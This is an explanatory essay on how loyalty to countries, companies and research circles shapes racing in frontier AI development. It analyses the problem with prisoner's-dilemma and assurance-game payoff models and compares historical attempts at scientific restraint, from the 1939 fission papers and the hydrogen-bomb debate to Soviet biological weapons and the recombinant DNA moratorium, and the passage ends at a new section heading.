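# How National and Group Loyalties Drive Arms-Race Dynamics in AI Development

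## Restraint, loyalty and defection: the basic ideas

An AI arms race is a contest in which companies or countries build artificial intelligence faster, and with fewer precautions, than they would if nobody else were building it. The term comes from military rivalry, where two countries that would both be better off without a weapon often both acquire it. The main contestants are the United States, China and the frontier labs, which are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. One proposed cause is loyalty, because people want their own country, company or circle of colleagues to win. The competing explanations are money, ambition, fear and conviction, any of which can also lead to a decision to race.

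Many of the people building frontier AI think it might kill everyone. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that AI developers earnestly believe the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), publicly agreed. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

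In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document that sets out how its AI model should behave, Anthropic calls its decision to build AI a "calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. The argument depends heavily on the premise that AI is coming whatever Anthropic does. This is because other developers are building it, and they can defend their own work in the same way by pointing to Anthropic.

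### Countries, companies and research circles

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes several overlapping races, among states, among firms and among researchers, each with its own incentives. States want security and military advantage, while companies want customers and investors. Researchers form looser circles of people who read one another's work and care about one another's good opinion. A circle may sit inside one lab or run across several.

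A single researcher usually belongs to all three groups, the company, the cross-lab circle and the country. Dylan Moore, for example, works on robotics at OpenAI. In July 2026 he joined employees of rival labs in signing a statement that asked the US government to help prepare for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development without stopping it. The signers worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. In a comment preserved in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a plain-text copy of the signatures and remarks, Moore supports the aim but also insists that "the United States should maintain its edge in AI".

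People also differ in where they draw the line between "us" and "them". Alex Zhao, also at OpenAI, wrote that coordination among American labs was feasible and that an arms race with China was the much larger threat. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, complained that the two companies were focused on beating each other. Someone who shares Zhao's view could willingly slow down alongside a competitor across town but refuse to do so alongside a laboratory in Beijing. Calling a researcher "loyal" therefore means little unless we know which group the researcher is loyal to.

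### Four reasons for the same act

Restraint, as the word is used here, is a shared understanding, written or not, that certain work will wait, stay within limits or not happen at all. Defection is doing that work, or dropping the commitment, while others expect one to keep to it. A company that never joined any understanding can race without defecting. (Game theorists are looser, and call the uncooperative move "defecting" whether or not anybody promised anything.)

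Suppose a lab agrees with its competitors to delay a certain kind of training run, then does it anyway. An engineer who worked on the run might have acted out of group loyalty, which means caring about the success of her country, company or circle beyond what she personally gains from it. Or she might have feared that a rival was about to do the same, wanted the money or the credit, or sincerely believed that the technology was safer in her lab's hands than in anyone else's.

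An outsider sees the same training run whatever the engineer's motive, which makes a difference only when circumstances change. If she acts out of fear, she will stop once she can see that the rival has stopped. If she acts for gain, she will stop when the reward goes away. If she truly believes her lab is more careful, she should be content to let a still more careful lab take the lead, though this is a demanding test that few people ever face. If she would be sorry to lose even to a friendly competitor who was just as careful, her remaining motive is loyalty.

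In practice people mix these motives. Anthropic's "calculated bet" combines fear of less careful developers with belief in its own care, and it is also convenient for a well-paid employee to believe. Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. That weakens the suspicion that his alarm was marketing, but it shows very little about why his colleagues stayed.

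### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of the situation. In both, sides A and B each decide once whether to hold back or race, without seeing the other's choice. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
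|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Trust doesn't solve this, because A would do better by racing even if it were certain that B would hold back. A promise to hold back therefore changes nothing unless breaking it carries a penalty.

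Assurance game:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Only the 3 and the 4 have changed places, but the best reply to restraint is now restraint. The best reply to racing is still racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains the game with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. If every hunter stays at his post, they all eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter likes stag best, but one may still run because he suspects that another has misunderstood the plan, can't control himself, or has suspicions of his own.

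Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is worth 4p to A and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so A does better by holding back when p is above two thirds. Conditional commitments and verification can both raise p. A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back that applies only while named others also hold back. Verification is any means by which one side can check that another is keeping an agreement. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a US–China race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a "trust dilemma". They also argue that verification could be far from perfect and still suffice, because the trust required falls as joint restraint becomes more valuable relative to a joint race.

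The prisoner's dilemma remains the more popular description. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies it to the labs, and Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) starts its model of the US–China race from it. People's public statements seldom settle which game they are in. When Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic signed the July statement, he wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." A player in either game could say that. The games differ in whether he would still want his own lab to slow down once everyone else had.

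*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, works out how the game changes with the perceived chance of disaster. Let W be the value of winning the race, D the size of the loss if the AI escapes control, and p now the chance of that happening. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. Building alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD. Joint restraint beats building alone once p exceeds W / (W + D), and at that point the prisoner's dilemma turns into an assurance game. The threshold is 50% if disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

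Abraham and Kavner's team at RAND, the US policy research organisation, reach a compatible result: countries speed up when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk, and cooperation becomes more stable when the risk is larger. The two camps disagree mostly about the numbers. But the forum post uses the same probability of disaster, p, for everybody, whereas developers who believe they are more careful than others will use a lower p for themselves. For example, if a lab director thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, she would rather race even against a rival who holds back whenever she puts the risk below 10%. She may put it at 15% for the field but only 5% for her own lab, and so choose to race.

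### The security dilemma

Neither table shows where distrust comes from. Jervis traces it to the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid German coasts and seize German trade and colonies. Germany built a fleet, which Britain saw as a weapon aimed at itself. Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* summarises the point that states with fundamentally compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war.

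Abraham and colleagues note that the problem is worse when nobody can tell defensive equipment from offensive equipment. AI is hard to classify this way because people can use a model that finds software flaws either to fix them or to break in.

Jervis also found a British army memorandum from 1903 that ranks three outcomes of railway building near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain gained a defensive advantage if it alone built a line, while Russia gained an offensive advantage if it alone built one. If both built, the advantages cancelled out, and Britain had spent a good deal of money to be no better off. The memorandum recommends building. As Jervis points out, it never mentions joint restraint, in which neither side builds.

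Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited, that is, of holding back alone, drives the security dilemma most strongly. States that could survive being cheated can wait and see, but those that might not will arm at the first ambiguous sign.

### What rivalry does to the numbers

Fear, though, is different from ill will, and an example with made-up numbers illustrates the difference. In an assurance game, each side gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. To represent ill will, each side then subtracts w times the rival's payoff from its own. At w = 0, a side is indifferent to the rival's payoff, and at w = 1 it minds the rival's gain as much as it enjoys its own.

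| Outcome for one side | Formula | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 − 4w | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Races alone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 − 2w | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Holds back alone | −3w | 0 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −3 |

Racing was always the better choice against a rival who races. Once w passes 0.25, 3 exceeds 4 − 4w, so racing is also better against a rival who holds back. Yet both sides still prefer joint restraint to a joint race as long as w is below 1. When w is between 0.25 and 1, therefore, rivalry alone turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, without the technology becoming any more dangerous or profitable.

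The damage starts earlier than 0.25. The trust needed for restraint works out at (2 + w) / (3 − 3w). With no rivalry that is 67%. At w = 0.1 it is 78%, and at w = 0.2 it is 92%. (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of AI races has a related quantity, enmity, which is how bad a rival's success is in one's own eyes, from 0 for indifference to 1 for as bad as a disaster.)

Loyalty changes a lab's best strategy only when it is comparative, meaning that the lab's staff want to finish ahead of the other lab and not merely do well. If they just care twice as much about their own side, all of its payoffs double, but its best response to each of the other lab's choices stays the same.

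Fear has a different effect. Suppose w is zero again, but being left behind is a catastrophe, worth −6 instead of 0. Restraint now requires 89% trust, which may be more than anyone has, but the game is still an assurance game, and good verification could still provide that trust. Personal gain, like rivalry, can turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. With a bonus of 1.5 for racing, racing alone is worth 4.5 and joint restraint only 4, even if neither side bears the other any ill will. So a race with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma is not, by itself, evidence of loyalty.

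Snidal (1991) also gives reason for caution, finding in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that caring about relative position hinders cooperation between two actors, but matters much less if the original game was not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still with more than two competitors. The example above begins as an assurance game, and ill will changes it easily because the payoffs of 3 and 4 are so close. If joint restraint were worth 10, w would have to pass 0.7 before the game changed. If Snidal's result about numbers carries over to AI, ill will should do more harm between two countries than among four or five labs.

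### Uncertainty, repetition and divided sides

Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. The w example does leave out a lot.

The basic arms-race game assumes that players know all the payoffs, but real rivals have to guess at them and at each other's capabilities. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what the technology can actually do. Some uncertainty can favour restraint. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues present a model in which moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence widens the range of cases where pausing is rational,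 because neither side can be sure that a sprint would win. They also model unequal sides, and find cases in which the leader prefers to pause but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

The players in the example also choose only once. Jervis observes that a prisoner's dilemma repeated indefinitely no longer has a single rational answer and starts to resemble the stag hunt. Repetition can also create a dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game where two reckless players earn 2 each in a single round and two careful ones earn 1 each, so there appears to be no dilemma. But risk builds up over the rounds. Once the maximum risk of losing everything passes about 13%, two careful players do better over the whole race, though the reckless move remains tempting in every round.

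Finally, "side A" consists of many people. Leaders cannot bind their successors, as Jervis notes, and colleagues disagree. Among the signers of the July statement, Luke Bennett of Anthropic saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down", while Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing without proper care could do more harm than good. Michael Thiessen, also of Google, wanted to work with China, which he said had shown a desire to collaborate on safety. Moore wanted to keep America's edge over its competitors. Each of them would put a different w into the table, and a rival abroad has to guess whose w the company or the country will act on.

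## Physicists and biologists who tried to hold back, 1939 to 1992

Scientists worried about what rivals would do with their discoveries long before frontier AI existed. Between 1939 and 1992, physicists and biologists tried several times to delay, limit or give up work they thought dangerous. Many of the archives have since opened, so historians can compare what one side feared with what the other was doing.

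### Szilard, Joliot and the fission papers

At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, can split the nucleus of uranium. If each split, or fission, released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power or destroy a city. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been looking for such a reaction since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that the proposal got a cool reception. British physicists found secrecy alien to science, and they suspected Szilard of wanting money because he had patented his ideas.

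Szilard tried again when news of fission reached New York in January 1939. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" By Szilard's account, Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if people may die of it. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the danger, while Szilard thought they should assume it was real and take precautions.

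On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a strong nuclear physics group in Paris. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, which would be especially dangerous "in the hands of certain governments", and promised to cable if the Americans decided to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

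The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to have the journal hold the papers back. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority. When he learned of the French paper, he said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. He also thought that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot would have to stop publishing too, because they would know his results and he would not know theirs.

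On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would submit papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. The American commitment was conditional. Eugene Wigner, another of the group, warned a colleague in Britain that American scientists might lose out if others published and they did not. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy would work but went along with the plan. A competing group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington also went along with it.

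Joliot's group answered that the plan was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Carnegie group's work. This was a misunderstanding, since the Carnegie physicists had seen a few neutrons that emerge seconds after fission, too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this by cable and asked again. Joliot replied that he thought it best to publish now, and the Columbia physicists released their papers too.

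In a letter of 19 April, Joliot told Szilard that he agreed with the principle of a pact, but that it could only work if it covered every laboratory able to do the research. His only stated reasons were that others were working on the question and that journals and newspapers were already explaining the energy that fission might release. Years later, members of his group recalled other reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. The group could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, promoted as far as they knew by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia physics. If others published first, the French might also struggle to raise money for nuclear power. The plan would have protected the group's scientific credit, but an unprinted manuscript would have done little to impress investors. The recalled reasons are more believable than those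 in the letter because they are less flattering. They include principle, fear of being exploited and ambition, but show little sign of loyalty to France.

Joliot had never joined the pact, so he did not break it. He and his colleagues believed that scientists everywhere were hard at work on the problem, but according to Weart only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. On 7 April the French sent a second paper, which put the number of neutrons per fission at between three and four (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Three German scientists alerted their government, two of them by writing to the War Office, and a British physicist alerted his. Publication therefore helped start the German research that Szilard had feared.

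### Self-censorship in America

Szilard kept trying, and in February 1940 he withheld his own paper on how to build a nuclear reactor. He asked the US government's uranium committee to organise secrecy, and suggested paying young physicists who withheld papers before they had made their names. The committee did nothing, though an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the physicists might censor themselves.

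Meanwhile Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually sided with Szilard. German physicists later mismeasured the same quantity and abandoned carbon. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never had enough of it.

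In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published an important step towards plutonium, a second material for bombs, because they did not realize their work was connected with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was writing to journal editors to propose a voluntary scheme. Authors would send papers on fission to his committee, which would circulate the sensitive ones privately and publish them later with their original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the scheme covered all American fission research.

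The main change since 1939 was the war. German troops were overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Breit also needed to persuade only a few editors, who could refuse to print a paper. The physicists had to give up only publication, and they kept working towards a chain reaction. Group loyalty made this kind of restraint easier because it was meant to hurt the other side.

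Withholding research can also alert rivals to it. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgii Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and no American responded. Ptak, a bookseller who writes on the history of science, quotes the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin as saying that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. Flerov later noticed that American journals carried no new papers on nuclear physics. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

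Rudolf Peierls, who had worked on the Allied bomb, doubted that the letter alone would have been enough. He wrote in The New York Review of Books (1995) that Soviet spies had also obtained information about German research and a British report that a bomb was feasible. Stalin restarted nuclear research in 1942 but did not order a crash programme until after Hiroshima.

### Los Alamos after the German threat

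Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to its Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, had persuaded himself that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. His *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) describes his shock in March 1944 when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. When it became evident late that year that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He later told a contributor to The New York Review of Books (2005) that he left because of the news about Germany, not Groves's remark.

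That writer knew of no other scientist who left. A few, including Lise Meitner, had refused to take part in the first place, as a commenter on *Remembering Joseph Rotblat born on this day in 1908* points out. From conversations before he gave notice and long after the war, Rotblat collected the reasons of those who stayed:

- The most common was scientific curiosity. People wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and felt that the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test.
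- Others thought that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly.
- Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone.

These were the scientists with a social conscience, and Rotblat considered them a minority. He thought most of the others were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

The scientists who stayed were not defecting, because nobody had agreed to stop. The case is valuable because the feared rival disappeared while the work continued, which rarely happens. Anyone working solely out of fear of a German bomb should have stopped, and almost nobody did. It is harder to say what replaced that fear, because Rotblat doesn't say how many scientists had each motive. Wanting to save the lives of one's countrymen is a form of group loyalty, but curiosity and career worries are not.

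A new rivalry was also replacing the old one. By the autumn of 1944, Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, were recommending peacetime work on far more powerful bombs (Galison and Bernstein, *In Any Light*, 1989). Physicists in Germany had feared an American bomb. According to Plokhy's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, Werner Heisenberg, the key figure in the German project, worried about it more than anyone.

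Rotblat's departure could not influence anyone at the time, because he had to keep the reason for it secret. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that the evidence was false, but they still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was going. As a cover story, he said he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. He later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West met to discuss nuclear weapons. Even so, forty years later he could not guarantee that he would behave differently in a similar situation.

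### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, sooner than the US government had expected. Some American scientists and politicians responded by demanding an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", in which an atomic bomb would set off the fusion of heavy forms of hydrogen. The power of such a bomb has no natural limit, because designers can keep adding fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers, whom Oppenheimer chaired, whether to make that effort.

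When the General Advisory Committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949, none of the eight members present supported an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb, even though they thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. In their report, they also called for more work on atomic weapons for battlefield use and for studies of how to produce bomb material faster (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

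The members disagreed about what kind of promise the United States should make. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the Super. They argued that it might become "a weapon of genocide", that building it would not deter the Soviets from doing the same, and that existing atomic bombs were sufficient for retaliation, and they hoped to set an example. Fermi and Rabi condemned the weapon just as strongly but proposed a conditional commitment, in which the president would invite other nations to join a solemn pledge. Any nation that broke it would eventually have to test a bomb, and existing instruments would very probably detect the test without inspectors.

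If the two countries were in an assurance game, the Fermi–Rabi plan could have worked. The United States had just detected the Soviet atomic test from a distance, so the plan's claim about detection was realistic. But as Galison and Bernstein point out, Fermi and Rabi never explained why America would need the Super once the Soviets had it, if atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. The committee had supported slower work on the weapon since 1947, and it didn't explain why it changed its mind. Fermi had favoured such work during the war, opposed it in late 1945, favoured it again by 1947 and opposed it in October 1949, which is hard to explain by fixed moral conviction alone.

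Supporters of the Super argued mostly from fear. Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, asked his colleague Henry Smyth whether the Soviets could build it and whether they might try. Smyth answered yes to both. Strauss then asked whether America could do without it. "I don't know," Smyth wrote, and asked whether the country could bear the international situation it had helped to create. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets alone to have the weapon. The physicist Karl Compton thought it foolish to forgo the weapon without inspections. Senator Brien McMahon saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. Strauss also showed some enmity toward the Soviets when he told President Truman that "a government of atheists" would not give up a weapon on moral grounds.

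The Atomic Energy Commission voted three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb, but on 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would try to build it. Advocates had warned that the Soviets might already be ahead. Holloway shows in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) that these advocates had no information to support the warning, and that the US government learned nothing about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme until August 1953.

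The Soviets did have a programme, prompted by intelligence from America, and by 1950 their physicists had about as many ideas to work with as the Americans did. But one team spent years, until early 1954, on a design like the Americans' original, unworkable one. Another developed a layered bomb that Andrei Sakharov had proposed in 1948, and tested it in August 1953. The Soviets first tested a hydrogen bomb of the modern type in November 1955, three years after the Americans. Truman's decision and the American tests of 1952 and 1954 each made the Soviet effort more urgent. This is close to a textbook security dilemma, except that the Soviets were not merely reacting to the Americans.

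Historians and participants disagree about whether restraint could have worked. The weapons physicist Herbert York argues in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers were basically right. A reviewer of Holloway's research in The Independent concludes that the case for restraint is hollow, because Soviet research was advancing under its own momentum. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a weakness. These objections are strong against the majority's plan to set an example, but weaker against the Fermi–Rabi pledge, which asked the Soviets only for something the Americans could observe and which nobody ever offered them.

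### Bethe and Sakharov

Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, opposed the hydrogen bomb and then helped to build it. When Teller asked him to return in October 1949, he had grave misgivings and at first refused. A biography by Los Alamos National Laboratory dates his change of mind to the outbreak of the Korean War the following summer. In *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, written in 1954 and published in 1982, Bethe says he went back hoping to prove the weapon impossible, which would have made both the United States and the Soviet Union safer. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam ended that hope in the spring of 1951 when they found a design that could work, but Bethe stayed on. He still regarded the hydrogen bomb as a calamity, but wrote that anyone already in a race "clearly must endeavor to win it".

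This position can be consistent, because in an assurance game a person can sincerely oppose starting a race and then try to win it once the other side is racing. But winning looks less urgent in light of Bethe's own article, in which he argued that America would still have been in quite a good position even if only the Soviets had built the hydrogen bomb. According to published figures that he could neither confirm nor deny, America could have dropped 1,000 atomic bombs of half a megaton each, against a few one-megaton Soviet bombs. If he was right, the United States was, in Jervis's terms, a state that could survive being cheated and could therefore wait.

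Oppenheimer, too, came to support work on the hydrogen bomb once he saw the 1951 design. His earlier opposition still counted against him in the security investigation that ended with him losing his clearance in 1954, while nobody on the American side was penalized for wanting to race.

Sakharov began work on the Soviet bomb in 1948. The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* quotes his memoirs on why he did it. He wrote that he had no real choice about joining, but that the energy he put into the work was his own. The chance to do "superb physics" was a lesser reason, since he could have found other problems to amuse him. His main reason was an inner certainty that the work was indispensable. He felt committed to what he took to be Stalin's goal of making the country strong enough to ensure peace after a devastating war.

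He later described his position in those years as almost a mirror image of Teller's, with the USSR in place of the USA. He also admitted that because he had already given so much to the cause, he had created "an illusory world" to justify himself. This complicates his account of his motives, because his commitment to the work may have strengthened his belief that it was necessary, in which case that belief can't fully explain why he was committed.

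### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, went further than anything the physicists had achieved. Its members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme, much of it through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian developer of drugs and vaccines. The convention had no inspectors to discover this outright defection.

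Ken Alibek was a military doctor who rose to be Biopreparat's second-in-command. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he recalls a KGB officer telling him as a recruit that a treaty banned biological weapons work, and that the Americans had signed it too but were lying. Alibek believed him. In December 1991 he visited American sites with a Soviet delegation, and the disused and converted buildings he saw convinced him that the Americans had no offensive programme. He writes that his superiors still wanted a report that they did have one. He resigned soon afterwards and moved to the United States in 1992.

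As a defector, Alibek has good reason to present himself as a deceived patriot, and other specialists have doubted some of his claims about what the programme achieved. But the suspicion he describes had some basis. In 1975 US senators revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order to destroy it. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, later argued that the FBI had used double agents to feed Soviet intelligence false reports of secret American weapons work. If so, American deception may have helped keep the Soviet programme going.

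Ambition, as well as fear and loyalty, drove Soviet work on biological weapons, since biologists could use the supposed American threat to get laboratories. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas give a large role to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who persuaded Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. Military money also helped Soviet biology recover from the years when Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin favoured, had suppressed genetics.

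The programme escaped punishment for almost two decades. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

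### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In July 1974, while Biopreparat was still new, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried most about giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and inserting DNA from viruses that cause cancer in animals. About 150 people, some from the Soviet Union, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They replaced the moratorium with graded rules, under which riskier experiments needed stronger containment and the most dangerous remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made its own version of the rules a condition of funding.

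Berg later recalled that scientists around the world had kept to the moratorium. He is not a neutral witness, but no serious breach has come to light since. The rules that followed were tested in 1977, when a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was competing to copy the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, and a Senate committee later questioned them about the incident.

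Biologists in 1974 were as ambitious as the physicists of 1939, and cloning the insulin gene could bring them money as well as fame. But their moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted only about seven months, delayed everyone equally, and did not require anyone to trust an enemy. Restraint held in open university laboratories, but it failed in secret military laboratories that were using some of the same techniques in the same years.

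### Comparing the cases

The table leaves out Los Alamos in 1944, where nobody proposed a shared restraint.

| Attempt | Rivals | Could others see a breach? | Military value | Who could punish a breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | Laboratories in friendly countries | Yes, in print | Possible but uncertain | Nobody | The French declined to join |
| Fission papers, 1940 | American laboratories, with Germany as the common enemy | Yes, in print | High | Journal editors | Largely kept |
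| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | United States and Soviet Union | Yes, after a test | High | The other country, by building its own | The US never offered a pledge |
| Biological weapons, 1972–92 | United States and Soviet Union | Rarely | High, in Soviet eyes | Nobody in practice | The Soviet Union broke it |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Laboratories competing for credit | Usually, in print | Low for most participants | Funders and journals | Largely kept |

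Restraint could fail even when breaches were easy to detect. Everyone could see what Joliot published, and a hydrogen bomb test would have been hard to hide. In the two attempts that succeeded, someone could also refuse participants something they all wanted, such as a grant or a place in a journal, but no one had that power over the United States and the Soviet Union.

Scientists also had to give up less in these same two attempts than in the others. American physicists stopped publishing in 1940 but continued their research, and most biologists lost only a few months of work. The five cases differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much of the success came from the power to punish and how much from how little scientists had to give up.

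Loyalty sometimes supported restraint, as it did for Breit in 1940, when the restraint served the physicists' own side. But it also helped the Soviet programme recruit Alibek. In several of the failures, people also misjudged what their rivals were doing, as volunteers do in laboratory experiments on rival groups. The French imagined competitors who did not exist, and Alibek believed an American programme was still running after it had ended.

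Much of the evidence on motives comes from the participants, who usually wrote after they knew the outcome. Bethe wrote his history of the hydrogen bomb in some anger at a book that had attacked Oppenheimer. Sakharov remembered proposing a giant nuclear torpedo and feeling ashamed when an admiral was disgusted by it. But the American Institute of Physics' *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker* notes that the idea was not his, and that Stalin had endorsed it in 1952. Letters from the time can also omit motives. When Joliot gave Szilard his "only" reasons for publishing, he left out the worries about competition and money that his group later remembered.

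## Experiments on rivalry between groups, from 1954 on

Psychologists can study more directly how belonging to a side affects people by sorting strangers into groups and watching how the groups treat each other. The letters and memoirs of physicists and biologists cannot show this effect, because those scientists chose their own sides. If people with no quarrel start competing once they are put in different groups, membership alone can cause rivalry. Some experiments can also separate loyalty to one's own group from ill will towards the other group and from fear of it.

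### Two summer camps

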